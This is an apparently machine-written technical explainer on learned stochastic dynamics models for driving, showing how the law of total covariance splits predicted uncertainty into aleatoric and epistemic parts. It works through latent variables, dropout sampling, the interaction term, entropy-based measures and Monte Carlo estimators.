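# Separating noise from model ignorance in learned stochastic dynamics models with the law of total covariance

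## What does a stochastic dynamics model predict, and what are its two kinds of uncertainty?

A dynamics model, or forward model, is a function learned from recorded data that predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. Robots and self-driving cars use such models to try out actions in simulation before taking one. The wider literature classifies them as "world models". According to *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), they differ from other predictors in that a user can ask what happens under a particular action, chain the answers into a trajectory of any length, and pass the result to a planner or controller.

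A stochastic dynamics model predicts a distribution over possible next states instead of a single state. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in this distribution that arises because the system is random, or appears random given the model's inputs. Epistemic uncertainty is the spread that arises because the training data may have too few examples of similar situations to determine what the model should predict. The law of total covariance splits the predicted covariance into two parts, which researchers interpret as these two uncertainties.

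### States, actions and rollouts

*Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (Henaff, Canziani and LeCun, 2019) builds a forward model for a self-driving car in dense highway traffic. It uses 45 minutes of camera footage of six lanes and an onramp on a highway in the San Francisco Bay Area. The footage yields 5,596 car trajectories, or about two million single-step transitions.

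The state describes one car and its surroundings. It consists of an image of 117 by 24 pixels and four numbers for the car's position and velocity. The image's three colour channels hold the lane markings, the neighbouring cars (as plain rectangles) and the car itself. The action a is a pair of numbers, the change in speed and the change in direction. The network predicts the next image and the next four numbers from the last 20 states and an action. The prediction is f(s, a; θ), where s is the last 20 states and θ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

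Each prediction covers only one short time step. To predict further ahead, the program feeds the predicted state back into the model with a new action, and repeats. The resulting simulated trajectory is called a rollout. Henaff and colleagues trained their model on rollouts of 20 steps and showed some that ran for 200.

The other drivers are the hard part. They accelerate suddenly, change lanes and merge, and *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) still names their unpredictability as a major challenge for automated driving. Suppose that a car in the next lane will, a few seconds from now, either have kept its lane or have moved 4 metres sideways into the gap ahead, with equal probability. The mean, or probability-weighted average, of its sideways shift is 2 metres. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here 4 square metres. Suppose also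 that the driver slows by 2 metres per second when merging and holds speed otherwise, so that the drop in speed has mean 1 and variance 1. The two quantities move together, and their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their means, is 2. A covariance matrix collects all of this in a square table, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere:

| | Sideways shift | Drop in speed |
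|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 4 | 2 |
| Drop in speed | 2 | 1 |

The highway model's next state contains 3 × 117 × 24 + 4 = 8,428 numbers, so its full covariance matrix has about 71 million entries. Henaff and colleagues reduce the matrix to its trace, the sum of the variances on the diagonal.

### Why a single best guess blurs

A deterministic model has to answer the question about the neighbouring car with one number. Training usually minimises squared error, and the number c that minimises ½(0 − c)² + ½(4 − c)² is 2. The model therefore places the car astride the lane marking, where neither kind of driver ends up. The same holds for a next state s′ with any number of dimensions, because

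E‖s′ − c‖² = tr Cov(s′) + ‖c − E[s′]‖².

The trace does not depend on the prediction c, so the best training can do is set c equal to the mean. In an image, this averaging happens pixel by pixel, so two equally likely positions of a car become two half-bright rectangles, and many possible positions become a smear.

Researchers met this problem in video prediction before they met it in traffic models. *Learning to Linearize Under Uncertainty* (2015) traced blurry video predictions to it and proposed an extra input that could switch between equally likely outcomes. *Stochastic Variational Video Prediction* (2017) isolated it in a toy dataset of four-frame videos whose motion was random by design. A deterministic network trained on squared error predicted the average of all outcomes, while a network with a random input produced a different plausible video for each draw. In the highway model,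 the blur grew with every step of the rollout. A blurred prediction looks wrong, and it also hides information that a planner needs, because the output is 2 metres both when the car is sure to straddle the line and when it is equally likely to stay in its lane or merge.

### The latent variable

The model handles this with the extra random input, the latent variable z, which represents whatever the state and action leave undetermined. The prediction becomes f(s, a, z; θ). In the merging example, a network could learn to output 0 metres when z is negative and 4 metres when it is positive, so random draws of z would produce both futures and nothing in between. Adding random noise to the output of a deterministic network would be simpler, but *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) notes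 that additive Gaussian noise can describe only limited patterns. In this example, it would produce a single bell curve around 2 metres.

The difficulty is that nobody records z. The cameras show that a driver merged, and no column in the data gives the value of z that should go with merging. Henaff and colleagues solve this with a second network, an encoder, that receives the answer during training. One training step runs as follows:

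1. Take a recorded state s, the action a and the true next state s′.
2. Feed s and s′ to the encoder, which outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of z.
3. Draw ε from a standard normal distribution and set z = μ + σε. (Writing the draw this way lets the training signal pass back through z into the encoder.)
4. Compute the prediction f(s, a, z; θ) and adjust both networks to lower the loss

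L = ‖s′ − f(s, a, z; θ)‖² + β · KL(q(z | s, s′) ‖ p(z)).

Here q is the normal distribution that the encoder outputs, and p(z) is the prior, a standard normal distribution for every input. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much q differs from p. For these two distributions it equals ½ Σ(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), summed over the dimensions of z. It is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1 in every dimension.

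Without the KL term, the encoder could copy as much of the next state s′ into z as fits. Training error would be tiny, but the model would be useless at prediction time, when there is no next state to copy. The KL term penalizes the information that z carries about s′, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the merging example, counting only the sideways shift, a network that ignores z has an expected squared error of 4. A network in which z identifies the outcome has no squared error, but its KL term averages at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the information in one fair coin flip. Once β exceeds about 5.8, identifying the outcome gives a higher total loss than ignoring z, and the prediction moves back toward the blurred average.

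The loss also has a Bayesian derivation, in which β expresses how much error the model should expect to remain when z is known. A Gaussian error of variance β/2 on each output gives exactly the loss above, apart from constants. (The appendix by Henaff and colleagues states this variance as 1/β, which does not match the loss they arrive at.)

The program no longer uses the encoder after training. It draws z from the prior because, as Depeweg and colleagues explain, there is no other evidence about z when the outcome is unknown. Drawing a new z at every step of a rollout gives one possible future, and repeating the rollout with new draws gives another. The highway model's samples stayed sharp over 200 steps. They differed from what happened next in the recorded traffic, which is expected because the recording shows only one of the possible futures.

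### Dropout as a sample of networks

Varying z in one trained network shows the range of futures that network predicts, but not whether the network is right. Ideally, we would check this by comparing many networks that all fit the recordings and seeing where they disagree. In Bayesian statistics, the ideal collection of networks is given by the posterior, a probability distribution over the weights θ that favours weights in proportion to their prior plausibility and to how well they explain the data. Networks that are probable under the posterior should agree where data are plentiful, but can differ far from the data. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of useful size, so practitioners sample from an approximate posterior instead.

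Dropout provides one with little extra computation. It was first used to reduce overfitting. During training, the program sets each hidden unit to zero with a fixed probability, making a new random choice for each example. The pattern of zeros is called the dropout mask. Henaff and colleagues drop each unit with probability 0.1 at every layer. Practitioners usually switch dropout off after training and scale the weights to compensate.

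Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on during prediction. Zeroing a unit has the same effect as zeroing a column of the next weight matrix. If M is the trained matrix and b is a random list of zeros and ones, the network runs with the weights W = M · diag(b). Each random mask is therefore a random draw of weights, so dropout defines a probability distribution q(θ) over networks. (In their formulas p is the probability that a unit survives, so the drop rate of 0.1 above corresponds to p = 0.9.) They showed that ordinary training with dropout and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, approximately minimises the KL divergence between q(θ) and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. On this reading, each mask is a draw from an approximate posterior. To measure the model's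 uncertainty at some input, we run the network several times with different masks, compute the variance of the outputs, and add a constant for observation noise.

The method needs no change to the network. Gal and Ghahramani illustrated it on about 200 readings of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the training period, a network with dropout switched off predicted a nonsensical value with high confidence. With dropout left on, the predictions were just as nonsensical but had a wide spread. Later work disputes how well that spread reflects model ignorance in general.

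The highway model has both random inputs. Its approximate posterior treats z and θ as independent, so a program can hold the mask fixed and vary z, or vary the mask and average over z.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares guessing the result of a coin toss with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while no book could tell them how the coin will land.

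The aleatoric part of a forward model's spread is the covariance that z causes within one network, averaged over networks. The epistemic part is the covariance of the networks' average predictions. Suppose ten networks each give even odds that the neighbouring car merges. They all predict a mean of 2 metres, so the whole variance of 4 is aleatoric. If instead five networks are certain the car stays and five are certain it merges, the total variance is still 4, but all of it is epistemic.

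The distinction matters because the two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. Depeweg's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with Bayesian Neural Networks and Latent Variables* (2019), borrows the example of a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis. If the doctor knows too little about the disease, they should consult the literature or a colleague. If they have learned too little about the patient from the examination so far, reading will not help, and they should order more tests.

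That last case counts as aleatoric in Depeweg's scheme, even though more tests would reduce the uncertainty. The usual definition of aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible should therefore be qualified to mean irreducible for a model with these inputs.

### How the inputs decide what counts as noise

Indicator lights are a clear example of this dependence. The highway model represents each neighbouring car as a plain rectangle, so its state contains no lights. Frossard, Kee and Urtasun (2019) note in *DeepSignals* that without the turn signal, a parked car can look equally likely to stay put or to pull out into traffic. For a model that receives only rectangles, the two outcomes are equally likely, and a thousand more hours of the same data would not change that.

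Adding the signal light to the state reduces this variance. Suppose 90% of drivers who merge signal first, and 10% of those who stay have a signal on by mistake. If merging and staying are equally likely beforehand, the probability of merging is 90% when the signal is lit and 10% when it is dark. In either case, the variance of the sideways shift is 16 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.44 square metres, down from 4. The traffic is the same as before, but the model can now predict the other 2.56 square metres of variance from whether a car is signalling.

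Adding the signal light as an input reduces the variance on average but can increase it in a particular case, and *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about added inputs in general. On a stretch of road where only 5% of drivers merge, the variance without the light as an input is 0.76. If 90% of merging drivers and 5% of the others signal, a lit signal makes merging about as likely as not and raises the variance to about 4, although the average over all cars falls to 0.45.

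A new input can also increase epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. The highway model would have to learn what a flashing light means in each lane and at each speed, from recordings in which most lights are off. A real system also relies on a detector that makes mistakes, so some of the noise that the light could remove would remain. Frossard and colleagues' detector misclassified 24% of active signals.

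*Impact of Traffic Lights on Trajectory Forecasting of Human-driven Vehicles* (2019) describes a similar case at intersections. Without information about when a red light will change, a forecaster can reasonably predict that a waiting car will stay still, but this prediction fails badly once the light turns green. A radio link that sends the light's future schedule to the vehicle removes that uncertainty.

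Whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory therefore depends on the modeller's choices as well as on the world. Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. An engineer who can add a camera feed may call uncertainty about the merging driver's intention epistemic, while one who has only the rectangles must treat it as noise. For a forward model with fixed inputs, "aleatoric" in practice means the spread that would remain after unlimited data of the same kind.

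Calling epistemic uncertainty "reducible" needs a similar qualification. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions. All the training data come from the first, where outcomes are fair coin flips. The outcome in the second depends on a single hidden bit, and the flips carry no information about it. The uncertainty about the second region is entirely epistemic, because knowing the bit would remove it. No amount of further data from the first region reduces this uncertainty, but one observation from the second removes it completely. A highway model trained only on dry roads could have the same problem with ice. More dry-road footage might not improve its predictions of braking on ice at all, while a short recording from a winter road might improve them a great deal.

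In 2018, Depeweg and colleagues introduced the method of separating the two kinds of uncertainty by applying the law of total variance to Bayesian neural networks with a latent input and a single output. A year later, Henaff and colleagues extended it to covariance matrices and video prediction, using different dropout masks to produce different networks. They used an estimate of the epistemic part as a penalty when training a driving policy.

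## How does the law of total covariance split the predicted covariance?

The law of total covariance applies to any random vector that depends on two sources of randomness. For a forward model with a fixed state s and action a, those sources are the latent variable z and the network weights θ, which change with the dropout mask. The law states that

Cov(f) = Cov_θ(E_z[f]) + E_θ[Cov_z(f)].

The first term is the epistemic part and the second is the aleatoric part. This is still the standard interpretation, and the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives it for ensembles whose members each output a mean and a variance.

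### Deriving the identity

Write m for E_z[f], the average prediction of one network, and μ for the average of m over all networks.

1. Split each prediction's deviation from the overall mean into a deviation within its network and a deviation of the network itself: f − μ = (f − m) + (m − μ).
2. Multiply each side by its own transpose and average over z and θ. The left side becomes Cov(f), and the right side becomes E[(f − m)(f − m)ᵀ] + E[(m − μ)(m − μ)ᵀ] + E[(f − m)(m − μ)ᵀ] + E[(m − μ)(f − m)ᵀ].
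3. Remove the two products that mix f − m with m − μ. For a fixed network, m − μ is a constant and f − m averages to zero over z, so both products average to zero.
4. Read off what remains. For a fixed network, (f − m)(f − m)ᵀ averages to Cov_z(f), and averaging over networks gives the aleatoric part. The average of (m − μ)(m − μ)ᵀ is the covariance of m across networks, which is the epistemic part.

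The derivation requires only finite variances, so the distributions need not be normal. Because the identity holds exactly even for a badly wrong model, the algebra alone cannot show that one part measures noise or that the other measures model ignorance.

Both parts are positive semidefinite, meaning that uᵀCu is never negative for any vector u, where C is either part. This holds for any covariance matrix, because uᵀCu is then the variance of the weighted sum uᵀf. The epistemic part is itself a covariance matrix, and the aleatoric part is an average of covariance matrices, so it holds for both. The variance of any weighted sum of the outputs therefore splits into two non-negative parts, and we can say, for example, that 30% of the variance in a car's position is epistemic. A covariance between two outputs has no such percentage, because the two contributions can have opposite signs.

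### A worked example

Suppose a forward model predicts a car's position p′ in metres and its velocity v′ in metres per second:

p′ = θ₁ + θ₂z

v′ = 2θ₁ − θ₂z

Here z is standard normal, and θ₁ and θ₂ are independent, with means 2 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 each. Each pair of values (θ₁, θ₂) is one network. The weight θ₁ sets the centre of the prediction, and θ₂ sets the size of the noise.

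To find the epistemic part, we first average the network's prediction over z. Since z has mean zero, this average is (θ₁, 2θ₁). The variance of θ₁ is 0.25, so the position has variance 0.25, the velocity has variance 4 × 0.25 = 1, and their covariance is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

To find the aleatoric part, we hold the weights fixed, so only θ₂z varies. This term enters the two outputs with opposite signs, so each output has variance θ₂² and their covariance is −θ₂². The average of θ₂² over networks is the squared mean of θ₂ plus its variance, 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

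| | Variance of p′ | Covariance | Variance of v′ | Trace | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic part | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Aleatoric part | 1.25 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | −0.75 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 2.81 |

### Reducing a matrix to one number

Planners usually need a single number. The trace is the simplest choice because the traces of the two parts add up to the trace of the total. Here 1.25 + 2.5 = 3.75, so a third of the variance is epistemic. Depeweg and colleagues take square roots to avoid squared units, but standard deviations do not add in this way. The roots of the two parts are 1.12 and 1.58, while the root of the total is 1.94.

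The trace depends on the units, however. Changing velocity from metres per second to kilometres per hour multiplies every velocity variance by 3.6², or 12.96, and raises the epistemic share of the trace from 33% to 43%, although the model has not changed. The highway model's trace sums the variances of pixel brightness, position and velocity, so its weighting is just as arbitrary. Henaff and colleagues rescale their penalty to make it comparable across types of output and rollout lengths.

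The trace also discards the off-diagonal entries, which can matter more than the variances. Suppose the planner predicts the car's position one second later by assuming constant velocity. That position is p′ + v′ = 3θ₁, in which the noise cancels. Its variance is 2.25, all of it epistemic, although the epistemic share of the trace is only a third. The variance of 2p′ − v′ = 3θ₂z is 11.25, all of it aleatoric.

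Tracking systems use the off-diagonal entries directly. A Kalman filter, a standard tracking algorithm, combines a running estimate with each new measurement and weights them by their covariances. In *Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Russell and Reale (2019) give the filter a full covariance matrix from a neural network. The network outputs a prediction and a noise covariance. They run it several times with different sampled weights, then add the covariance of the predictions to the average noise covariance.

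In the worked example, suppose an exact sensor finds the car 1 metre further along than predicted. Under the total matrix, the velocity estimate should fall by 0.75/1.5 = 0.5 metres per second. The epistemic matrix alone would raise it by 2, because a network that places the car too far back also predicts too low a velocity. The aleatoric matrix alone would lower it by 1. A filter that received only the variances would leave the velocity unchanged.

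The determinant does use the off-diagonal entries. Its square root is proportional to the volume of the ellipsoid that the covariance matrix describes. Changing units multiplies the determinant by the same factor for every input, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. But the determinant is zero whenever there is no spread in at least one direction. Both parts of the example have determinant zero, although neither is small and their sum has determinant 2.81. The highway model has the same problem. A covariance estimate from K dropout masks has rank at most K − 1, so with 8,428 outputs its determinant is zero unless the program samples more than 8,428 masks.

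*Regression Prior Networks* (2020) can use the logarithm of the determinant because if either its epistemic or its aleatoric matrix has a nonzero determinant, so does the other. One network outputs a distribution over possible means and noise levels, and under that distribution the epistemic matrix is always the aleatoric matrix divided by a number κ. The two kinds of uncertainty therefore always have the same shape, so this model could not represent the worked example, where they point in different directions.

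### The interaction term

The standard formula fixes a network and varies z inside it. The law holds equally well the other way round:

Cov(f) = Cov_z(E_θ[f]) + E_z[Cov_θ(f)].

Averaging the example over networks gives (2 + z, 4 − z), and the covariance of this vector over z has trace 2. The covariance across networks at a fixed z has trace 1.75 when averaged over z. The total is still 3.75, but the share from differences between networks is now 47% instead of 33%.

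The difference is the interaction term, which exists because z has a larger effect in some networks than in others. When z and θ are independent, every prediction is the sum of the overall mean and three uncorrelated terms: an effect of the network, an effect of z and their interaction. Here the interaction is (θ₂ − 1)z in the position and −(θ₂ − 1)z in the velocity, and its covariance matrix has trace 0.5.

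| Component | Variance of p′ | Covariance | Variance of v′ | Trace | Label with θ fixed first | Label with z fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the network | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | epistemic | epistemic |
| Effect of z | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | aleatoric | aleatoric |
| Interaction | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | aleatoric | epistemic |

This is a two-way analysis of variance. In a farm trial with several wheat varieties and several fertilisers, it separates the effect of variety, the effect of fertiliser, and the extra effect of particular combinations. Sobol indices, which are used to find the inputs that matter most in a simulation, express the same components as shares of the total variance. An input's first-order index counts only its own effect, while its total-effect index also counts its interactions. The standard epistemic share is the first-order index of θ (33%), and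 the standard aleatoric share is the total-effect index of z (67%), which includes the whole interaction.

The aleatoric part excludes every contribution from the weights only if z has the same effect in every network, although Depeweg and colleagues and Henaff and colleagues both describe it as ignoring any such contribution. In the example, 0.5 of the 2.5 comes from uncertainty about the size of the noise, which data could remove. *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification* (2011) classifies a similar uncertainty as epistemic, namely the unknown variance of a noise variable known to be Gaussian with mean zero.

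The problem arises in any model that learns its own noise level, such as a network that outputs its own variance or takes a latent input. In *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)*, Haq (2026) distinguishes noise variance that is the same for every sampled set of weights from variance that changes with the sample. Haq's main experiments use one constant variance for all models, which rules out the interaction.

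The standard order is still worth keeping because its aleatoric part is the model's best estimate of the noise that would remain after unlimited data. That noise depends on θ₂, which is uncertain. If more data established that θ₂ is exactly 1, the aleatoric trace would fall from 2.5 to 2, but if θ₂ turned out to be 1.5, it would rise to 4.5. Averaged over the model's current distribution for θ₂, the trace stays at 2.5.

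Fixing z first also assumes that a given value of z has the same effect in every network. Suppose one network predicts a sideways shift of z and another predicts −z. Because z is symmetric around zero, both networks predict the same distribution of outcomes. Yet their average at any fixed z is zero, so fixing z first would classify all the variance as epistemic. Separately trained networks could easily differ in this way. Dropout masks of one network share most of their weights, so z is more likely to have the same effect under each mask, but this isn't guaranteed.

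A program can estimate the interaction separately by running every mask on the same draws of z. A large interaction indicates that the "noise" figure depends heavily on which network produced it.

### Measuring uncertainty with entropy instead

Variance does not register disagreement about the noise because the epistemic part compares only the networks' means. Entropy compares whole distributions. The entropy of a prediction, H(y) = −∫ p(y) ln p(y) dy, is large when the probability is spread thinly over many outcomes. Depeweg and colleagues give this split alongside the variance version:

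H(y) = I(y; θ) + E_θ[H(y | θ)].

The average entropy within each network is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the mutual information I(y; θ), which measures how much knowing the right network would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much observing the outcome would be expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, used this second interpretation to arrive at the split while working out which data point a learner should collect next.

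The variance and entropy versions apply the same definition to different losses. As *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) explains, the aleatoric part is the loss the best prediction would still have if the true θ were known, and the epistemic part is the extra loss from not knowing it. Squared error gives the variance version. In the worked example, the best guess has an expected squared error of 3.75 without knowledge of θ and 2.5 with it, so the epistemic part is 1.25. Log loss, which is −ln of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, gives the entropy version. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) extends the definition to other ways of scoring forecasts of continuous quantities.

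The choice of loss can reverse a ranking. Consider five predictions of a neighbouring car's sideways shift, with mutual information in nats (a fair coin flip carries ln 2 ≈ 0.69):

| Situation | Epistemic variance (m²) | Aleatoric variance (m²) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet lane, normal distributions | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Busy merge, normal distributions | 0.25 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Half the networks predict ±1 m, half ±3 m | 0 | 5 | 0.69 |
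| Half are certain of 0 m, half of 4 m | 4 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Half are certain of 0 m, half of 8 m | 16 | 0 | 0.69 |

The busy merge has 25 times the epistemic variance of the quiet lane but less than a tenth of the mutual information. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, relates the two measures by the formula ½ ln(1 + epistemic variance / aleatoric variance). The formula is an upper bound on the mutual information if every network predicts a normal distribution with the same variance, and it is exact if the networks' means are also normally distributed. Mutual information therefore measures disagreement relative to the noise. This makes it suitable for choosing new data, because a single observation of a noisy merge provides little evidence about which network is right. Variance is the better guide for a planner trying to avoid a collision, because half a metre of disagreement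 matters just as much in noisy traffic as in quiet traffic.

Kirsch's formula stops being a bound when networks differ in their noise levels. In the third row of the table, for example, both groups of networks predict an average shift of zero, so the epistemic variance is zero. But a single observation of the car would show which group is right, so the mutual information is as high as it can be for two equally likely groups.

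In the last two rows, the disagreement doubles from 4 to 8 metres, but mutual information, the entropy-based measure, does not change because the outcome already identifies the right group at 4 metres.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the measures also react differently to the base rate. Suppose two networks give merging probabilities of 40% and 60% on one road, and 1% and 21% on another. The variance between the probabilities is 0.01 on both roads, but the mutual information is 0.02 nats on the first and 0.06 on the second. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) attributes such differences to the choice of loss, because shifting all the predictions by the same amount leaves their spread unchanged under squared error but not under log loss. Researchers have mostly studied these properties for classification. *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression*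 (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2026) proposes axioms for comparing the measures on continuous outcomes.

Entropy has practical drawbacks for a forward model. The entropy of a continuous variable can be negative, as it is for a normal distribution with a standard deviation below about 0.24, so an aleatoric part of zero does not mean there is no noise. Mutual information can also be infinite, as in the worked example, where p′ + v′ equals 3θ₁ and one noiseless observation would therefore reveal θ₁ exactly. Adding noise to the outputs makes it finite, but its value then depends heavily on the assumed noise level. Depeweg and colleagues also warn that entropy is difficult to estimate in high dimensions. With 8,428 outputs, a sum of variances is far easier to compute.

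### Who decides which part is epistemic?

The law of total covariance splits a covariance according to whichever variable the modeller conditions on, and the modeller then names one part noise and the other model ignorance. The labels used so far come from conditioning on the weights, but other authors condition on a different variable and use the same two names.

*Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) conditions on the full state of a system, although its model receives only part of that state as input. It counts the variance caused by the missing part as epistemic. In the earlier turn signal example, this convention would make 2.56 of the 4 square metres of variance epistemic, because a model that received the signal as input would not have that variance. For the highway model, which never receives the signal, the same 2.56 square metres are aleatoric.

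*Uncertainty Quantification in Probabilistic Machine Learning Models* (Ajirak, Ravishankar and Djurić, 2025) uses a model that infers a latent variable from the observed components of a data point, then predicts the missing ones. The paper applies the law of total variance, conditioning on this latent variable, and calls the resulting spread epistemic, whereas Henaff and colleagues and Depeweg and colleagues call the spread over z aleatoric. The labels differ because observing more components of the same data point would narrow down the latent variable, while the forward model has no evidence about z until the next state arrives.

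*Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* (Zhang and Cui, 2026) uses no distribution over weights. It describes how a robot could predict the movements of people around it. The perception half of the proposal is KNOWN, an existing network that reconstructs a person's three-dimensional body from an image. KNOWN outputs a normal distribution over the body state Y, which consists of pose and shape. A program samples Y, computes where the joints of each sampled body would appear in the image, and takes the covariance of those positions. KNOWN also outputs a noise covariance for the joint positions. By the law of total variance, the total covariance is the sum of these two matrices. Zhang and Cui call the noise covariance aleatoric and the spread caused by Y epistemic.

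Like the highway model's z, Y is a random input that a program samples while the network's weights stay the same. Zhang and Cui acknowledge that the epistemic term does not come from a posterior over weights and that its support is empirical, though that support is substantial. The images with the highest epistemic term had an average joint error of 81.3 millimetres, against 58.1 for all test images. Further training that gave more weight to images with a wide spread over Y reduced this group's error to 70.3 millimetres, so at least some of the error came from ignorance that training could remove.

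But the group also includes images in which much of the body is hidden. If a table covers someone's arm, even a model trained on unlimited images would have to spread its prediction over several arm positions, and that spread is aleatoric by the definition used for the highway model. KNOWN's epistemic term can therefore identify images on which the reconstruction is likely to be poor, but it does not distinguish an unfamiliar pose, which more training data would help with, from a hidden arm, which needs a second camera.

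## How are the two parts estimated by sampling?

The averages over z and θ in the law of total covariance have no closed form for a neural network, so a program estimates them by running the network many times. It draws K dropout masks, runs the network with M latent samples under each, and compares the spread within masks with the spread between them. The simplest version of this calculation counts some of the noise as epistemic. The size of this error depends on M and on whether every mask receives the same latent samples.

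### The algorithm

For a given state s and action a:

1. Leave dropout switched on and draw K masks, numbered k = 1, …, K.
2. For each mask, draw M latent samples from the prior and compute the predictions f_km, keeping the mask fixed for all M runs.
3. Average the predictions within each mask: f̄_k = (1/M) Σ_m f_km.
4. Compute the covariance within each mask: C_k = 1/(M − 1) · Σ_m (f_km − f̄_k)(f_km − f̄_k)ᵀ.
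5. Average these covariances over the masks. The result, Â, estimates the aleatoric part.
6. Compute the covariance of the K averages: B̂ = 1/(K − 1) · Σ_k (f̄_k − f̄)(f̄_k − f̄)ᵀ, where f̄ is the mean of all the predictions. This is the plain estimate of the epistemic part.

The divisor in step 4 matters when M is small. Some software divides by M by default, which multiplies the aleatoric estimate by (M − 1)/M. In the previous section's two-output example, where the aleatoric trace is 2.5, four latent samples per mask would then give an average estimate of 1.875.

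Step 2 is easy to get wrong. Standard dropout layers draw a new mask for every item in a batch, so if a program sends all K × M runs through the network together, each run gets its own mask instead of sharing one within its group. Each "within-mask" covariance then estimates the total, 3.75 in the example, and the covariance of the group averages estimates the total divided by M. The mistake is hard to notice because the program raises no error and the figures look plausible.

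### Why the plain epistemic estimate is too high

The mask average f̄_k is not the network's true average prediction, because it comes from only M draws of z. Some of the differences between mask averages are therefore leftover noise. To find out how much, we can apply the law of total covariance to f̄_k itself. If each mask receives its own fresh latent samples, the average of M independent draws has covariance Cov_z(f)/M within a mask, so

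E[B̂] = epistemic part + (aleatoric part)/M.

In the example, the true epistemic trace is 1.25. With M = 4 the plain estimate averages 1.25 + 2.5/4 = 1.875, and with M = 1 it averages 3.75, which is the total variance. Using more masks reduces the spread of the estimate but not its bias.

This excess is largest where the traffic is noisiest, so it can mislead a planner that only compares actions, whereas a constant excess would not affect the comparison. Suppose that a busy merge has an epistemic variance of 0.25 and an aleatoric variance of 4, while an unfamiliar but quiet stretch of road has variances of 1 and 0.1, respectively. With four fresh samples per mask, the plain estimates of epistemic variance are 1.25 for the merge and 1.025 for the quiet road. The planner would treat the merge as less familiar, although the model's epistemic variance there is only a quarter as large.

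Step 5 provides the correction. Because Â is an unbiased estimate of the aleatoric part, B̂ − Â/M is an unbiased estimate of the epistemic part for any M of at least 2. Statisticians who study simulation have used this formula since the 1990s. *Subsampling to Enhance Efficiency in Input Uncertainty Quantification* (Lam and Qian, 2018) derives it for problems such as a simulated queue whose arrival and service times come from limited data. Their method resamples the data many times and runs several simulations on each resample. The resamples correspond to the masks, and the simulation runs correspond to the latent samples. Subtracting the simulation noise from the variance between resamples shows how much the answer depends on the limited data.

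Goda (2016), in *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo*, avoids the subtraction by running each mask exactly twice. The two predictions share a network but have independent latent samples, so the only reason for them to vary together from mask to mask is the network's average prediction. Their covariance across masks is therefore the epistemic part. For one output, the estimate is

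1/(K − 1) · Σ_k (f_k1 − f̄_1)(f_k2 − f̄_2),

where f̄_1 is the average of all the first runs and f̄_2 the average of all the second runs.

Both unbiased estimates can be negative. If the true epistemic variance is close to zero, sampling error will push its estimate below zero about half the time. Replacing negative values with zero is reasonable when reporting a single figure, but it brings back an upward bias, so a program that averages over many states should average before replacing any negative value.

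### Giving every mask the same latent samples

A cheaper way to reduce the excess is to draw M latent samples once and use them under every mask. The previous section wrote each prediction as the overall mean plus an effect of the network, an effect of z and an interaction. With shared samples, the average effect of z is the same for every mask, and it cancels when step 6 subtracts the overall mean. Only the interaction remains:

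E[B̂] = epistemic part + (interaction term)/M.

The interaction trace in the example is 0.5, against 2.5 for the whole aleatoric part, so the excess is a fifth as large:

| Latent samples per mask (M) | Plain estimate, fresh samples | Plain estimate, shared samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.375 |
| 25 | 1.35 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 1.275 | 1.255 |

When the masks share latent samples, subtracting Â/M from the estimate removes too much. At M = 4, it gives 0.75 instead of 1.25. The program should instead subtract an estimate of the interaction divided by M, which it can compute from the same runs. It first computes the residual r_km = f_km − f̄_k − g_m + f̄, where g_m is the average over all masks for latent sample m. It then sums r_km r_kmᵀ over all the runs and divides by (K − 1)(M − 1) to estimate the interaction. Dividing that estimate by M gives the excess to subtract.

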